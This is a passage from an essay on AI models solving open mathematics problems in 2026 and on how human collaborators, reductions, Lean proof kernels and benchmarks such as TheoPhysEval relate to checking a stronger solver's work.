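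Alman and Vassilevska Williams could thus improve on the solution where the model had stopped, as the Hong-Page theorem requires of a helper. But the model stopped because its session ended, so it may not have been stuck. Nobody reports asking it to simplify or extend the algorithm on its own, so we can't compare the researchers' work with what the model would have done on an equal budget. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the same month, so there was still room for improvement.

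People had made another essential contribution many years earlier, when theorists published a large collection of *reductions*, which are recipes for solving one problem with a method for another. Theorists had mostly used these to argue that problems were hard. If a fast method for problem B would also give a fast method for problem A, and nobody can solve A quickly, then B is probably hard too. Once the model found a fast method for one of these problems, the same recipes gave faster methods for many others. A strong solver can use published work like this without working with the theorists, so this contribution doesn't show that they would be useful as live helpers.

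Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used language models in some recent work on the equations of fluid flow. They credit its basic idea to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing it for several years.

### Results from a single prompt

In many other recent cases, people supplied little more than the question. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Paul Erdős made the conjecture in 1946, and it concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder, the model disproved it, and nine outside mathematicians verified the argument.

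In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, by Retraction Watch's count, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's earlier article *New Math from OpenAI* reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven with almost no guidance.

This figure is useful because the number of attempts in the other cases is unknown. A company would announce that a mathematician and a model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but it has little reason to announce failed attempts, with or without a mathematician. The published successes can show that a kind of collaboration can work, but not how often it does or whether it works better than a prompt alone.

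At least as of March 2026, a person could also supply the proof after a model had supplied the idea. In *AI Claude solves open problem unsolved by Knuth*, Guninski (2026) shared a report that Claude had found a way to construct certain routes through a network, and that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had then proved that the routes visit every point.

### How a simple program can check a stronger solver

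Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a program to check. Lean's central part, a fairly small program called the *kernel*, checks whether each step applies one of a fixed set of rules to facts already established. The check doesn't depend on why a step is useful or how anyone thought of it. A longer proof takes more time to check but no more skill. This makes the kernel much more reliable than the weaker judges in debates, who have to decide which argument is more convincing.

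*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes one set of independent checks, which Rubinstein ran with the help of Claude Code. All 175,187 files passed, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked about 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results and found no errors. The proof could be wrong only if several programs had missed the same mistake.

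As with the SAT solvers, a weak helper's bad suggestions may waste the strong solver's time, but they can't get a false theorem accepted.

### What a proof checker can't certify

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is about positive whole numbers. If someone wrote it in Lean and forgot to exclude zero, the formal statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A program could then produce a valid disproof of that statement, even though the theorem is true.

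Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggests asking about any such proof:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Programs can answer the second and third, and running several kernels largely settles the fourth. The first still depends on someone's judgement, though it usually takes far less work than reading the proof. In the Riemann case, Lean's main mathematical library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and a program confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, so he and Claude could not choose a more convenient version.

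A theorem's statement can be very short even when its proof is enormous. In August 2026, Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people occasionally commented on priorities, but that the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

A successful check also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Torres writes that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen studied OpenAI's announced result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Many of OpenAI's October papers had no Lean proof, and the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error.

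A checked proof may not help people understand why a theorem is true. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard making this complaint about the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao argues in the same essay that his field should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on explaining proofs and finding better ones.

People are already using AI for that work too. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude released a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but it depends on 13 statements that it doesn't fully prove. Such work may be very valuable to mathematicians, even if the AI systems don't need it to prove further theorems.

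No program can check Alpöge's account of who did what. He first said he hadn't released a written version of the proof because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this number was a joke and the true figure was about 60,000. The proof is correct either way, but his word is most of the evidence for how he and Claude found it. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the full record of their conversations.

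### When the model corrects the people

Where no formal checker exists, people who check a far stronger solver's work can be the ones who are wrong, so they may not remain useful even as checkers.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers had at first counted as wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but closer inspection showed that the human solutions were wrong.

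If the human solutions had always overridden the model's, they would have replaced right answers with wrong ones. If this had happened on three of the 49 problems, the selector's error rate would have been about 6%, and correcting the model's one real mistake would not have made up for it. The human solutions were more useful for showing which answers to recheck. When they disagreed with the model's, someone could go through both calculations and find the error, whichever side had made it.

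These were well-defined calculations, the kind of problem that suits the model best. The experiment didn't test whether people are better than the model at deciding which calculations are worth doing.

On the day Alpöge announced his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a separate 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the proof with the help of various AI models.
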